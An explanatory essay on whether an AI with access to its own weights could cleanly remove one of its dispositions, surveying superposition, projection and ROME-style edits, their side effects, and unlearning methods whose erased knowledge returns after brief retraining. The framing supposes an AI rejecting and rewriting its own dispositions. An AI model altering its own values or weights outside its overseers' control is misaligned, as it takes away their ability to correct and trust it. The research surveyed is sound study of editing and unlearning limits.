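# Entangled representations as a barrier to an AI editing its own dispositions

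## How a network holds a disposition and what a precise edit would require

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, that are set by training rather than by hand. Training makes small adjustments to the weights until the network predicts its training text well. This process produces capabilities, such as solving equations or writing code, and dispositions, which are stable tendencies to behave in a certain way, such as refusing some requests, flattering the user or repeating a sentence. If an AI rejects one of its dispositions and has access to its own weights, can it remove that disposition without changing anything else?

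Access to its own weights is no longer the main obstacle to an AI editing its dispositions. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion weights the tools to read and rewrite them, although the fault it worked on was a habit of not finishing its answers. The harder question is how a network stores a disposition, and whether any part of the network serves only that disposition.

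### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A network's weights stay fixed while it is in use, but its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, change with the input. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the hidden state or residual stream. The list passes through the model's layers in turn, 64 of them in the model that Fan and colleagues used. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP, a small network that works on each token by itself. Both blocks read the list, compute something from it and add the result back in. Each has an output matrix, a table of weights that converts the block's internal result into a form that can be added to the list. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into probabilities for the next token.

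A disposition must therefore change the stream to affect what the model writes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out a picture of these changes that much later work assumes. In this picture, a network has features, which are properties it has learned to register, and each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. The activations at any moment are the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. To find the direction for a behaviour, researchers commonly average the activations over texts that show it and subtract the average over texts that do not.

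Fine-tuning, model editing and steering are among the ways to change a disposition. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples and adjusts whichever weights reduce the error on them. Model editing computes a change to the weights directly. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged, so its effect lasts only while the steering is applied.

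### Distributed, entangled and redundant storage

Arguing that nobody could cut out a trained behaviour because it is "everywhere in the network" conflates three properties that have quite different implications for an editor.

A distributed behaviour depends on many weights, none of which matters much alone. This may make an edit laborious to find, but it does not make the edit imprecise. Adjusting the weights one at a time would be impractical, but a formula can change every entry of a matrix at once, and the change can still be small. In one session, Fan and colleagues' model settled on an edit that covered two whole output matrices and altered them by 0.6% and 0.1% of their overall size. The number of changed weights also does not predict how much effect an edit has. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit a much smaller model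 to improve its mathematics in three separate searches, and all three edits changed the same matrix. One changed 1,023 weights and raised accuracy by 29.45 percentage points, another changed about 1.04 million weights for a gain of 5 points, and the last changed 1.98 million for a gain of 27.3.

Entanglement is the sharing of weights or directions between behaviours, so that a change to one alters the others. Skill with formulas does not help an editor here, because the weights or directions it wants to delete also support other behaviours. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a model of clinical recordings in which age and pathology were so coupled that researchers could not suppress either one independently. An AI with a disposition entangled in this way would have to either keep it or accept the wider damage from removing it.

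Redundancy, the storage of one behaviour in several places, can make an incomplete edit look successful. An editor might delete one mechanism, retry the prompts that led to its discovery and see that the behaviour is gone, but a second mechanism can still produce the behaviour in another setting.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that ordinary training tends to produce entanglement and redundancy together. They compared small networks that each generate a single image, such as a skull. Some came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and others learned the same images by standard training. Although the outputs matched, the conventionally trained networks had split single concepts into disconnected pieces, which were mixed up with unrelated functions. The paper illustrates the risk with an image generator in which the neurons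 that change hair colour also change the foliage behind the person. The results are evidence about tiny networks, and the claim remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Kumar and colleagues present it.

Something similar may happen in a language model. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) compares two edits that both stop a small model from looping in its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra wrote one of them. The other came from training a small set of weights selected by gradient, a measure of how much a slight change in each weight affects the error. The edits covered 130,188 and 139,750 weights, and only 58 of those were the same. Two random selections of those sizes from the model's 873 million weights would share about 21, so the overlap is nearly three times what chance would give, but it is still fewer than one in 2,000 of the weights in either edit. This shows that more than one set of weights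 can control the same behaviour, so finding one set does not prove that all of them have been found. It does not prove that the model stores its looping twice, since the two edits could interrupt one process at different points.

Redundancy and entanglement also make each other worse. Redundancy forces the editor to delete more, and entanglement puts a price on every deletion.

### The projection edit

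The price can be calculated for the simplest precise edit there is, which weakens what a matrix writes along one chosen direction:

W' = W − a·u·uᵀ·W

Here W is an output matrix, u is the direction to weaken, scaled to length one, and a is the fraction to remove. For an internal input x, the original matrix adds Wx to the stream, and uᵀWx measures how much of that addition lies along u. The edit subtracts a(uᵀWx)u from Wx. This shrinks the component along u to (1 − a) of its former size and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. Setting a = 1 deletes the direction from the matrix's output. The model of Fan and colleagues used a = 0.05 on a direction that separated its finished answers from its unfinished ones.

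The edit also weakens any feature that is not at right angles to u. Suppose the same matrix writes a feature with direction v, also of length one, and let c be the cosine of the angle between u and v. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. At a = 1 the edit turns v into v − c·u, whose squared length is 1 − c². If c is 0.5, the feature loses 25% of its squared length, or about 13% of its length. In general, it loses a fraction (2a − a²)·c² of its squared length, so a gentler edit does less damage. At a = 0.05 the loss is only 2.4%, but the target keeps 95% of its strength.

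If nothing relates the two features, v is in effect a random direction and c is likely to be small. The squared cosines between v and a full set of n perpendicular axes always add up to 1, and a random direction is no more likely to align with one axis than another, so the average squared cosine is 1/n. In a stream of 5,120 numbers, a realistic width for a large open model, a full deletion therefore removes about 0.02% of an unrelated feature's squared length. In the small model in *A Bias in Disguise*, which has a width of 1,024, it removes about 0.1%. Even the worst-placed of a million random features in 5,120 dimensions would lose only roughly 0.5%.

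So if directions overlap only by chance, deleting one is nearly harmless. Serious damage requires either many deletions or structured overlap, in which training has placed the target close to particular features that the editor wants to keep. Deleting k unrelated directions removes an average share of k/5,120 from everything else, or 1% for about 50 directions and 10% for about 500.

A test by Fan and colleagues fits the first half of this conclusion. They overwrote eight rows of one output matrix with random noise, which corrupts eight of the numbers that the matrix adds to the stream. With noise at 20 times the normal spread of the weights, the model solved 70.8% of easy problems, against 69.8% for the undamaged model. At 60 times it solved 66.7%, and it failed completely only at 200 times. The test used just 24 mathematics problems, each answered four times, and would not have revealed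 a change in manners or refusals. Still, the network evidently tolerates a good deal of disturbance unrelated to its own structure.

The calculation leaves out two things. Later layers are not linear, so a small loss in a feature's length could change behaviour a lot or not at all. The formula also covers only one matrix, and every other output matrix can still write along u, so an editor has to edit all of them to clear that direction from the whole stream.

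### Superposition and structured overlap

Elhage and colleagues explain why we should expect features to overlap. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Because most features are absent from most inputs (few sentences concern both tax law and birdsong), a network can use these directions to store more features than it has dimensions. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, in which one active feature looks like slight activity in others.

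Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks that had to pass five features through two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent four times in five), it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Using projection to delete one feature from the pentagon also removes about 10% of the squared length of each neighbouring feature and 65% of each of the other two. Deleting one member of an opposite pair also deletes its partner. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this would generalise to real networks, and two dimensions are very different from 5,120.

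Shi and colleagues have since given a lower bound on the total overlap. For d features of unit length in m dimensions, the squared overlaps between different features sum to at least d(d − m)/m, or d/m − 1 per feature. If a model held 100,000 features in 5,120 dimensions, deleting an average one would remove from the others a combined squared length of at least 18.5 features. Spread evenly, that is a loss of about 0.02% each, the same as for random directions, and only a few of those features are active on any one input. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) concludes from the sharing of directions that modifying one feature inevitably perturbs others. That is correct, but it is of little use to an editor until somebody measures whether the perturbation is one part in five thousand or one part in four.

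Language models may well be crowded in this way. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) suggests that the assumption of weak superposition, common in earlier theory, may not suit them. The overlap also seems to be uneven, which matters more for an editor. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words occurred in a stretch of text. With only 200 numbers to hold a record, the networks grouped words by meaning. In a network with 1,000 numbers, the months formed a ring and "Christmas" lay near "December". This overlap was useful because the presence of one word helped the network to reconstruct the other. The grouping faded as the space grew to 800 numbers and came back when training penalised large weights, as is usual for language models. *Semantic Structure of Feature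 Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues, from a fairly small set of features with human ratings, that real models align related features and use the alignment to carry information, rather than keeping all features as separate as possible.

If dispositions behave like these words, the features closest to a disposition will be the ones that usually occur with it. An attempt to delete flattery would then be much more likely to damage encouragement or tact than arithmetic.

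The most direct evidence on behaviours comes from steering. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models of 4 to 12 billion weights along one behaviour at a time and had another model score the answers on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Random directions moved the scores by about 0.007, a difference we would expect if the representations of behaviours overlap in a structured way. Around 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, a trade between elaborate and terse answers, so many behaviours apparently share a few underlying axes. The number of side effects also depended on the behaviour steered. In one model, steering initiative shifted 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent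 shifted 9.

These results also count against the neat geometry of the previous section. The cosine between two directions is the same whichever one the editor starts from, so the formula predicts equal losses both ways. Ong and colleagues found that among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The best measure of similarity they tried explained at most 23% of the side effects. Much of what happens to other behaviours therefore depends on what later layers do with the change, and an editor cannot read it off the angles. (Steering pushes activations along a direction and deletion removes them from it, so the numbers themselves may not transfer.)

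Some features also need more than one direction. Shi and colleagues cite work that found days of the week and months arranged in circles, each occupying two dimensions. Deleting a single direction would remove only half of such a feature. Fine-tuning is imprecise too. The survey describes an analysis by Minegishi and colleagues in which training that amplifies one feature also amplifies its neighbours. When they removed the half of a mixed training set whose features lay closest to toxic ones, one small model's misaligned outputs fell from 87 to 57, a larger drop than when they removed the same number of examples at random.

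An editor with the right units can still sometimes make a precise edit, separating things that training combined. In another case from the same survey, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from data in which gender predicted profession. A person then looked through 67 internal features of a small language model and deleted the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the group it had classified least accurately rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, whereas deleting 55 features at random left it at 24.4%. The test covered only one task and one unwanted cue, and the person knew what to look for. In a larger model, the same method reached only 50.0%.

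### Three tests of a precise edit

A test of whether an edit removed the target disposition has to use prompts that played no part in finding the edit. It also has to cover several kinds of situation, because the network may hold the disposition in more than one place. In one search by Hu and colleagues on medical questions, a candidate edit gained 6.82 points on the questions used to develop it but lost 1.11 points on held-out questions.

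A behaviour that disappears after an edit may come back, either because a determined user finds the right prompt or because further training restores it by accident. If it comes back easily, the edit only suppressed the behaviour and did not remove what produced it. There is reason to suspect that this is true of the projection edit, which stops a matrix from writing along u but leaves in place both the earlier computation that gave rise to the disposition and the later layers that respond to u. To reverse the edit in one matrix, training would only have to add back a single term, a·u·uᵀ·W.

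Judging whether an edit is precise also requires checking what else changed, in both abilities and behaviours, and counting improvements as well as losses. The mathematics edit of 1,023 weights by Hu and colleagues also raised the model's scores on instruction following by 12.18 points and on a set of science problems by 20.10. The researchers could welcome those gains, but an AI that wanted to alter only one thing about itself would have to count them as side effects. Benchmarks of this kind measure only ability, so a model could keep the same scores while becoming colder or more compliant.

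Much of the well-controlled evidence on these tests concerns facts, such as the city in which a landmark stands, and it applies only partly to dispositions. A fact has a subject and a right answer, so an editor can check it with a modest set of rephrased questions. A disposition varies in degree and can appear in more situations than an editor could list, and flattery about a poem may or may not rely on the same mechanism as flattery about a business plan. If editors could not remove even one fact cleanly, that would be a bad sign for dispositions, but success with a fact would be weaker evidence that they could edit a disposition. However, the direction for a tendency that affects nearly every answer may be easier to find than the direction for a fact that rarely comes up, because the editor has far more examples to average over.

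## Editing a single fact

A single fact, such as an actress's first language, is about the smallest thing an editor could try to change in a language model. The edit should leave related facts, such as other actresses' first languages, unchanged.

### A layer as a table from keys to values

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the basis for many current methods. ROME treats the output matrix W of one MLP as a lookup table. The vector that enters W for a given token is the key, k. The result, Wk, is the value, which the MLP adds to the residual stream.

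Suppose an editor wants the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" to end with "English" instead of "French". (The example comes from CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false facts.) ROME first looks for the token and layer whose hidden state has the most influence on the answer. This is usually the last token of the subject, here "Darrieux", in an early or middle layer. The editor runs the model and records the key at that point, k*. Gradient descent then finds a value v* that would make the model answer "English" if it replaced Wk*. Finally, a formula computes the new matrix:

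W' = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The difference v* − Wk* is the shift needed to store the fact. C is the average of k·kᵀ over ordinary text, and it shows which key directions the model uses most. Editors estimate C from a sample, and *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) used 100,000 passages from Wikitext. The row (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ determines how much of the shift each input receives, and the denominator scales it so that k* receives the full shift, which gives W'k* = v*. The update has rank one because everything it adds to the stream is a multiple of this shift.

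Whereas the projection edit acts on every input, ROME aims to change the output for one input and leave the rest alone.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues extended ROME to many facts at once in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). Their method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and handled about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires each key to match its new value exactly, while MEMIT requires only a close match. Neither ROME nor MEMIT edits a fact in both directions, so an editor who changes "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" must separately change "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook".

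### How an edit leaks

Applying the new matrix to some other key k shows what the edit does to it:

W'k − Wk = (v* − Wk*) · (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The other key receives the same shift, multiplied by a fraction that measures its overlap with k*. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and all keys have length one, this fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two keys. A key with an overlap of 0.6 receives 60% of the shift, and a key perpendicular to k* receives none.

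An overlap of 0.01 is negligible for one edit, but the effects of many edits accumulate. Suppose 1,000 edits each pass 1% of their shift to the same key. If the shifts are equally long and point in independent directions, the squares of their lengths add, so the total is 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.32 times the length of one shift. If they all pointed the same way, the total would be 10 times that length.

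The figure of 0.01 is realistic for unrelated text. The average squared leak over ordinary keys is 1/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*). For a typical key this is 1/n, where n is the number of entries in a key, as with the random directions of the previous section. In these models n is on the order of 10,000, so the typical leak is 1/√10,000, or 0.01.

The edit mainly causes problems for keys that resemble k*. Because the key depends on the subject, other questions about Danielle Darrieux, whether about her language or her films, produce nearly the same key and receive nearly the whole shift. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes how ROME therefore samples prompts whose answers should not change and uses them in its search for v*. The formula itself protects only unrelated facts, so preserving other facts about the same subject depends on how well that search works.

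### What thousands of edits do

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), an early test of long edit sequences, applied edits one at a time to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. With both ROME and MEMIT, the model steadily got worse at recalling neighbouring facts and lost earlier edits, though it lost just over a third as many with MEMIT as with ROME.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*. They split each matrix into independent mappings, each of which links one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength. In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, the strongest mappings, which made up 5% of the total strength, were enough to recover about 62.6% of the original performance on GLUE, a set of language tests. Random changes of a fixed size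 did sharp damage when applied to the strongest mappings and almost none when applied to the weakest.

The researchers then used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits in 20 rounds of 100. Scores held for about ten rounds but had collapsed by the twentieth, when the strongest directions were nearly perpendicular to their original positions. In a separate run of 10,000 edits on GPT-J, the norm of one edited matrix, a measure of its overall size, rose from 106 to 20,947. It grew 3.7-fold between edits 2,000 and 10,000, whereas independent edits of equal size would have made it grow about 2.2-fold. The square-root estimate above is therefore optimistic for real sequences of edits, which evidently reinforce one another or grow larger.

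Their remedy, REVIVE, removes any component of an update that reads from or writes to the dominant directions. On Llama 3, editing with MEMIT alone reduced GLUE performance to near zero after 3,000 edits. AlphaEdit, which is designed to protect existing knowledge, lasted until about 8,000. Models edited with REVIVE kept an average of 86.34% of their performance after 10,000 edits, and the matrix norm in GPT-J reached only 163. In a test of 20,000 edits, REVIVE improved the rate of successful edits by an average of 75.1% over the same methods without it.

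After 10,000 edits with MEMIT and REVIVE, Llama 3's score on neighbouring facts fell from 89.73 to 62.17. The score measures how often the model gives the correct one of two answers a higher probability, so a model choosing at random would score about 50. REVIVE preserved the model's general abilities, but the edits still damaged much of its knowledge about similar subjects.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiEdit*, worked on long passages of text, which need several keys each. Their method chooses keys for which k*ᵀC⁻¹k* is large, since the leak formula makes these cheap to edit. It penalises changes along commonly used key directions and steers each update away from the keys of earlier edits. The team made 500 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on three GLUE tasks:

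| Task | Before editing | After 500 edits with ManiEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 83.6% | 82.5% |
| Paraphrase detection (MRPC) | 76.5% | 76.5% |

Models edited with two rival methods, AnyEdit and RECT, scored near zero on all three tasks after 100 edits. Guessing between positive and negative would be right about half the time, so these models had presumably stopped giving usable answers.

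AlphaEdit is meant to protect existing knowledge by projecting each update away from the directions that knowledge occupies. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, found that AlphaEdit's default projection removes only a few dozen directions and that switching it off hardly changes the results. Most of the benefit came from a simple penalty on large updates. When they made the projection stronger, neighbouring facts survived better, but the edits failed much more often because the removed directions also carried information that the edits needed. This is entanglement in the sense of the previous section.

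Their own method penalises changes to each weight according to its Fisher information, an estimate of how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. After 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 99.90% of the edits succeeded and the score on neighbouring facts was 75.68, compared with 99.79% and 73.25 for AlphaEdit. With the same penalty on every weight, the neighbour score was 72.22, so using Fisher information improved it by only about 3.5 points.

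### Whether the edits are real

A high success rate may mean only that the model has learned to produce a word after a name. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested this with nine editing methods, four datasets and two models, making 2,000 edits in each case. They asked the edited models to complete negated sentences, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They also reversed the test by editing in a negated sentence and then asking the ordinary question. The edited word should be rare in both cases. For MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it appeared this often:

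| Dataset | Ordinary edit, ordinary question | Ordinary edit, negated question | Negated edit, ordinary question |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% |

The way the methods work explains much of this. A language model reads from left to right, so its activations at "Darrieux" cannot depend on whether "is" or "is not" comes next. Both sentences therefore have the same key and receive the full shift. A fact learned in ordinary training also has to pass through this layer before later layers handle the "not", so the shared shift alone does not make the edit false. On Wiki-Counterfact, the edited word followed a negation in only 6.2% of cases, so later layers evidently can handle the "not" sometimes. The claim by Liu, Xu and colleagues that all the methods collapse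 entirely on all four datasets is therefore too strong. It would have been useful to know how often an unedited model completes a negated sentence with a fact it learned in training, but the paper's main tables do not include this control.

In their second test, which is harder to explain away, they gave the edited model the complete new statement and asked whether it was true. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced the new answer for 93.4% of CounterFact prompts but judged only 37.3% of the new statements true. On ZsRE the figures were 96.5% and 48.8%, and every method showed a gap on both datasets. Redundancy would explain this if the model uses partly separate mechanisms to complete and judge sentences, and the edit changed only the ones used for completion.

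Something similar happens in models that reason before answering. He, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, edited a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 to name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles. The edited model wrote "Dagobert? Wait, no" and settled on Clovis I.

Research on the newer methods has not answered this criticism. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge it but leave the new tests for later work, and the main experiments on ManiEdit and FisherEdit include no negated questions. There is also reason to doubt that REVIVE or FisherEdit would help with negation. Both change how an editor fits the update to a key, but when two sentences share a key at the edited layer, any update to the edited matrix changes its output in the same way for both. ManiEdit takes its keys from various points in a long passage, so this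 argument applies to it less directly.

### Ripple effects

Changing one fact should also change some others. If an edit moves a landmark from Paris to Rome, the model should also update the landmark's country and the language spoken around it, but not its height or builder. An edit can fail by changing too much or too little. The leak formula can't be used to determine which facts should change, because the shift it describes depends on how similar the keys are, not on what follows from the edited fact.

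He and colleagues measured whether edited models also get the consequences of a changed fact right. They call this "portability", and it covers other names for the subject, reasoning from the changed fact and the reversed relation. The models had to write their own answers, whereas many earlier tests supplied the correct preceding words at each step. After the full sequence of ZsRE edits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 69.49% of the original prompts and 55.50% of paraphrases. It got only 8.56% of the consequences right, compared with 3.68% before any editing.

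When a simple system looked up the new fact and placed it in the prompt, the model got 46.41% of these consequences right. The model could therefore reason from the fact in many cases, but the edited weights were not connected to that reasoning.

Single edits spread somewhat further but also lowered accuracy on unrelated questions. In the DeepSeek-derived model, a single ROME edit raised average portability from 4.36% to 17.99% and lowered accuracy on unrelated questions from 15.5% to 3.0%. A single AlphaEdit edit raised portability only to 8.88% and lowered that accuracy to 13.5%. These averages cover only 100 facts, but they suggest that a method may spread an edit further partly by disturbing more of the model.

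Yang and colleagues also used Olmo-3-7B-Instruct to test their method, FisherEdit, on Ripple, a benchmark built around such effects. FisherEdit succeeded on 97.30% of the edits but scored only 42.28 on facts that should have stayed the same, compared with 73.33 on CounterFact. How precise an edit appears depends heavily on which neighbouring facts the test includes.

General benchmarks can miss all of this. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, the DeepSeek-derived model averaged 53.12% on five mathematics tests, almost the same as the 53.47% it scored before editing, even though its portability was only 7.62%. (After 100 ROME edits, it scored zero in mathematics.)

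### From a fact to a disposition

Better editing methods can prevent some of the collateral damage from small edits. The same model that collapsed after 3,000 edits with one method kept most of its general abilities through 10,000 with another, and an AI editing itself could use the better method. Damage to neighbouring facts has been harder to reduce, and a disposition may have more neighbours than a fact does.

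A disposition may also lack the known key that these methods need. The editor in *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) searches the prompt for the name of an edited person or thing and replaces the model's internal representation of it only if the name appears. By contrast, no particular word marks when a model flatters someone.

Some attitudes do have a usable key. *CounterMoral* (2026) applied ROME to moral judgements by taking the key from the last token of the phrase describing an action. An editor could treat the judgement of one named action much like a fact, but a general leaning towards harshness or leniency would also affect judgements of actions nobody had listed.

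The editor could collect keys from many occasions and edit them all, but keys with 10,000 entries have at most 10,000 independent directions, and each independent key that the editor wants to protect completely uses up one of them. A disposition that appeared in enough unrelated contexts would use up all the directions in the layer. If the contexts shared a direction, one edit could cover them all, but it would also apply part of the shift to every other input with a component along that direction.

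## Unlearned knowledge that returns

A body of knowledge, such as how to attack computer networks, has no single key for an editor to change, so developers who want a model to lose it usually try to train it out, which is called unlearning. They collect a forget set of examples of what the model should lose and a retain set of examples of what it should keep. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted material would be the cleanest solution, but it costs about as much as training the original model.

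### How unlearning works

Ordinary training raises the probability that a model gives to its training text. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, lowers the probability of the text in the forget set. It has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) explain in *BLADE* that the gradients can therefore become arbitrarily large and destroy the model's other abilities, since the knowledge to be forgotten is entangled with the knowledge to be kept in the model's representations.

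Unlearning methods usually add a second goal to protect the knowledge the model should keep. In gradient difference, the model trains normally on the retain set while it unlearns the forget set. A variant penalises the model if its predictions on the retain set drift from those it made before unlearning.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the forgetting itself gentler. It treats the forget set as answers the model should disprefer, and minimises

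L = −(2/β) · E[log σ(−β · log r)]

Here r is the probability the model now gives to a text divided by the probability it gave originally, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). The multiplier is 1 at the start, when r = 1. With β = 1, it drops to about 0.02 once the text is a hundredth as probable as before, so the method makes only small updates on text the model is already much less likely to produce.

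Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead of outputs. It trains a few layers so that text from the forget set produces a fixed random vector in the hidden state. This scrambles the input to later layers. A second loss term keeps the hidden states for the retain set close to their original values.

BLADE, one of the newest methods, runs several steps of repair on the retain set before each small step of forgetting, and it stops unlearning a word once the model is uncertain enough about it. In four successive rounds of unlearning on news articles, it stayed stable while its strongest competitor collapsed. However, BLADE trains only adapters, small matrices that it adds to frozen weights, so anyone who switches the adapters off gets the original model back. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out that a method that freezes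 the original weights cannot erase the knowledge in them. They also found no theoretical guarantee that gradient ascent, which is meant to erase knowledge, actually does so.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

A model that no longer gives an answer may still contain it. Researchers can test for this by training the model a little further after unlearning and measuring how much of the knowledge returns. Deeb and Roger designed a version of this relearning test that distinguishes recovering a fact from teaching it again (*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, 2024).

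Under a strict definition, an unlearning process U has removed the answer Y to a question if the weights it leaves would have been the same, apart from chance variation, had the answer been different. In symbols, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where θ is the trained weights and I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate how much unlearned knowledge remains in a large model, so researchers estimated it. They chose facts that a model cannot infer from one another, such as the years in which unrelated events happened, and unlearned all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Retraining can restore the model's habit of answering such questions but cannot teach it the 157 facts it was not retrained on.

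The main experiments used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger tuned each method so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on retained material. For facts from the original training, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, retraining brought back much of the forgotten material.

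The 88% includes lucky guesses. If a model scored 60% on four-option questions before unlearning and 52.8% after recovery, its recovery rate would be 88%, but it would have regained 79% of its margin over chance, which is still most of the knowledge.

Deeb and Roger also checked that the test detects knowledge they knew was present. They taught a model invented birthdays while freezing the second half of its layers. They then froze the first half and applied unlearning only to the second half, so the knowledge had to still be in the first. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, but retraining on some of the birthdays quickly brought it back to 83% on the others.

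Invented birthdays also produced the main exception. When Deeb and Roger added them by ordinary fine-tuning and then unlearned them, gradient difference and training on wrong answers both kept the recovery rate below 35%. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so very little seems to have survived. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If the same is true of dispositions, an AI might lose a habit acquired late in training more easily than one acquired in pretraining. However, they tested only one dataset added by fine-tuning.

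Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, object that relearning tests can introduce the knowledge they are meant to detect. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model, on some questions from TOFU, a popular benchmark about fictitious authors, and its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU was written, so it could not have known any of the answers. The questions evidently contain patterns that help a model guess. Prompts can have the same effect. A specially optimised prefix raised another small model's score on hazardous biology from 39.9% to 53.8% without changing its weights.

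This objection weakens many published tests, but it does not explain the largest recoveries. Feng and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model that had unlearned hazardous biology with RMU. The model's accuracy was 64.4% before unlearning and 29.9% after, and training on just five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. Five examples could hardly teach a model the answers to more than a thousand questions. The birthday control also addresses the objection, by measuring how much the same retraining teaches a model that started without the knowledge.

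### Suppressing neurons and familiar sentence forms

*Erase or Hide?* offers a mechanism for shallow unlearning. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of a forgotten answer's probability to estimate how much the neuron raises or lowers that probability. True removal should weaken the neurons that raise it. In a 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model that had unlearned facts about celebrities, the researchers mostly found that other neurons had begun to lower the probability, while those raising it had changed less. They call the neurons that had begun to lower it "spurious unlearning neurons".

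They then retrained the unlearned models on part of the forget set, or on 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, and tested them on the remaining forgotten facts. The original model had answered 91.92% of the forget set correctly, and the unlearned models had answered none of the tested questions correctly before retraining.

| Unlearning method | After retraining on 10% of the forget set | After retraining on 30% | After ordinary instruction data |
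|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.42% | 73.33% | 16.71% |
| Gradient difference | 48.13% | 54.76% | 33.33% |
| RMU | 52.63% | 75.53% | 14.29% |
| NPO | 18.33% | 18.75% | 18.62% |
| SSIUU | 14.81% | 14.29% | 13.33% |

SSIUU, the researchers' own method, adds a penalty to gradient difference whenever opposition to the answer grows. It also preserved more of the retain set than gradient difference alone, scoring 84.70 compared with 81.03, while the original model scored 89.22. The large drop in recovery supports their explanation, since the penalty is the main difference between the two methods. But NPO did nearly as well on this model without the penalty. On the similar-sized Qwen 2.5, 47.91% came back with NPO and 29.41% with SSIUU after retraining on 30% of the forget set, so neither result is stable across models.

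In an experiment cited by Ren and colleagues, unlearning worked equally well whether it changed the regions thought to hold the knowledge or regions chosen at random. This also fits suppression, because changing almost any part of the network could plausibly suppress an answer but could not plausibly delete knowledge stored elsewhere.

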